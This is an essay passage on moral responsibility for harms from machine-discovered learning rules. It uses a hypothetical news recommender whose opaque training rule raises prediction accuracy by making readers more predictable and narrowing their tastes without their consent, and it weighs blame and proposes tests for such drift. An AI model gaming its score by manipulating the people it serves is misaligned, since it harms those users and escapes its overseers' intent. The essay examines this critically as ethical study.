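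People who use a hand-written rule such as MONA's may know which kinds of behaviour it encourages, but they may lose even this knowledge when they use a rule that was found by a search and that they can't read. This matters for blame, since we usually expect people to foresee a kind of harm rather than the exact event.

A lab can limit how much the search for a learning rule adds to Matthias's original problem by freezing the discovered rule and training hundreds of models with it before release, much as a drug company tests one compound on many patients. After thorough testing, the search adds little. If the lab skips this testing, a fault in the rule can reach every model that anyone trains with it.

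A search also involves more people, such as those who wrote the benchmark, ran the outer loop or adopted the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complexity makes it harder to establish who is responsible. Often, though, the difficulty is in finding the right person, which doesn't show that no one is responsible.

### A recommender that changes its readers

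Suppose a lab scores learning rules by how well the recommenders they train predict clicks over a month of simulated visits. The winning rule is a network that nobody can read, and it happens to favour recommendations that make readers more predictable. Nobody chose this mechanism or looked for it, and the lab publishes the rule after checking its accuracy. A news site trains a recommender with it, and within a year the site's readers, who would object if they knew, want a much narrower range of stories.

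By Matthias's argument, neither the lab nor the site is to blame for the drift. But he allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without a proper warning about their dangers. The lab gave no warning, so it might be to blame on the same grounds.

Others would hold the lab responsible for its earlier choice to let a search pick the rule by accuracy alone, just as a drunk driver who cannot brake in time is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. This reply works only if the lab could have recognized the risk when it made that choice. Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that an outer loop can increase such drift in simulation, so a lab that ran the search in 2026 has a weaker excuse than one that ran it in 2015.

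Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would. Neither requires anyone to have intended the harm. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who is responsible when nobody foresaw a harm, and negligence is the obvious charge if they should have. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

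cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a test for drift costs $20,000, the chance of serious drift is 5%, and the harm would be $2 million, so the expected harm is $100,000. Even if the test catches only half of such cases, it prevents $50,000 of expected harm, which is more than it costs, so skipping it is negligent. Skipping it might not be negligent for a hobbyist's site with 200 readers. The $2 million figure is the weak point in this calculation, because nobody knows how to price a change in someone's taste.

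Under strict liability, a company has to pay for certain harms even if it was careful. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law can make someone pay without showing that they had control, so the legal half of his conclusion is too strong. But having to pay doesn't mean that a company deserves blame. A court could also divide the cost between the lab, which controlled the score, and the site, which controlled the data and decided to use the rule.

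Finally, one can deny that there is a gap. If somebody was careless, that person is to blame, and if everyone took proper care, the harm was an accident. Matthias accepts this for a Mars vehicle that is controlled by radio with a 20-minute signal delay and falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The argument is less convincing for the recommender, because the drift was a regular way of improving the score rather than a freak event, and the site benefited from it.

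| Position | The lab | The news site | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Not to blame for the drift, but perhaps for giving no warning | Not to blame | A test that revealed the drift before release, while the lab could still act on it |
| Blame for choosing to search | To blame for selecting on accuracy alone | To blame if it adopted the rule without asking about side effects | Evidence that nobody could have suspected the risk at the time |
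| Recklessness | To blame only if it knew of the risk | To blame only if it knew of the risk | A message or test result showing what people knew |
| Negligence | To blame if a careful lab would have tested for drift | To blame if a careful site would have monitored its readers | A sound test that found no drift |
| Strict liability | Pays if the law puts the cost on makers | Pays if the law puts the cost on operators | Evidence that the rule didn't cause the drift |
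| No gap | To blame only if careless | To blame only if careless | Evidence about how much care each took |

A sound test would be to train one recommender with the discovered rule and another with ordinary gradient descent, then compare how far simulated readers' tastes drift when the two recommenders are equally accurate. Real readers may react differently, so the site could also show editor-chosen stories to a small group of readers and compare their tastes with other readers' each month, though this would detect drift only after it had begun.

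An unreadable rule is harder to inspect, but the lab could still test it by altering the clicks in later visits and checking whether the rule then trains the recommender differently on earlier ones. If it does, the rule may be rewarding recommendations for their effect on readers. A lab that found this and released the rule anyway could no longer claim it didn't know.

A discovery made in December can lead people to ask whether a careful lab would have run the same test in March. If so, the lab was negligent all along. The discovery can't show that the lab was reckless in March, because the lab didn't know then. A patent on the rule wouldn't show whether the lab was negligent or reckless, since inventors can know every line of what they claim without knowing how it will affect a site's readers.
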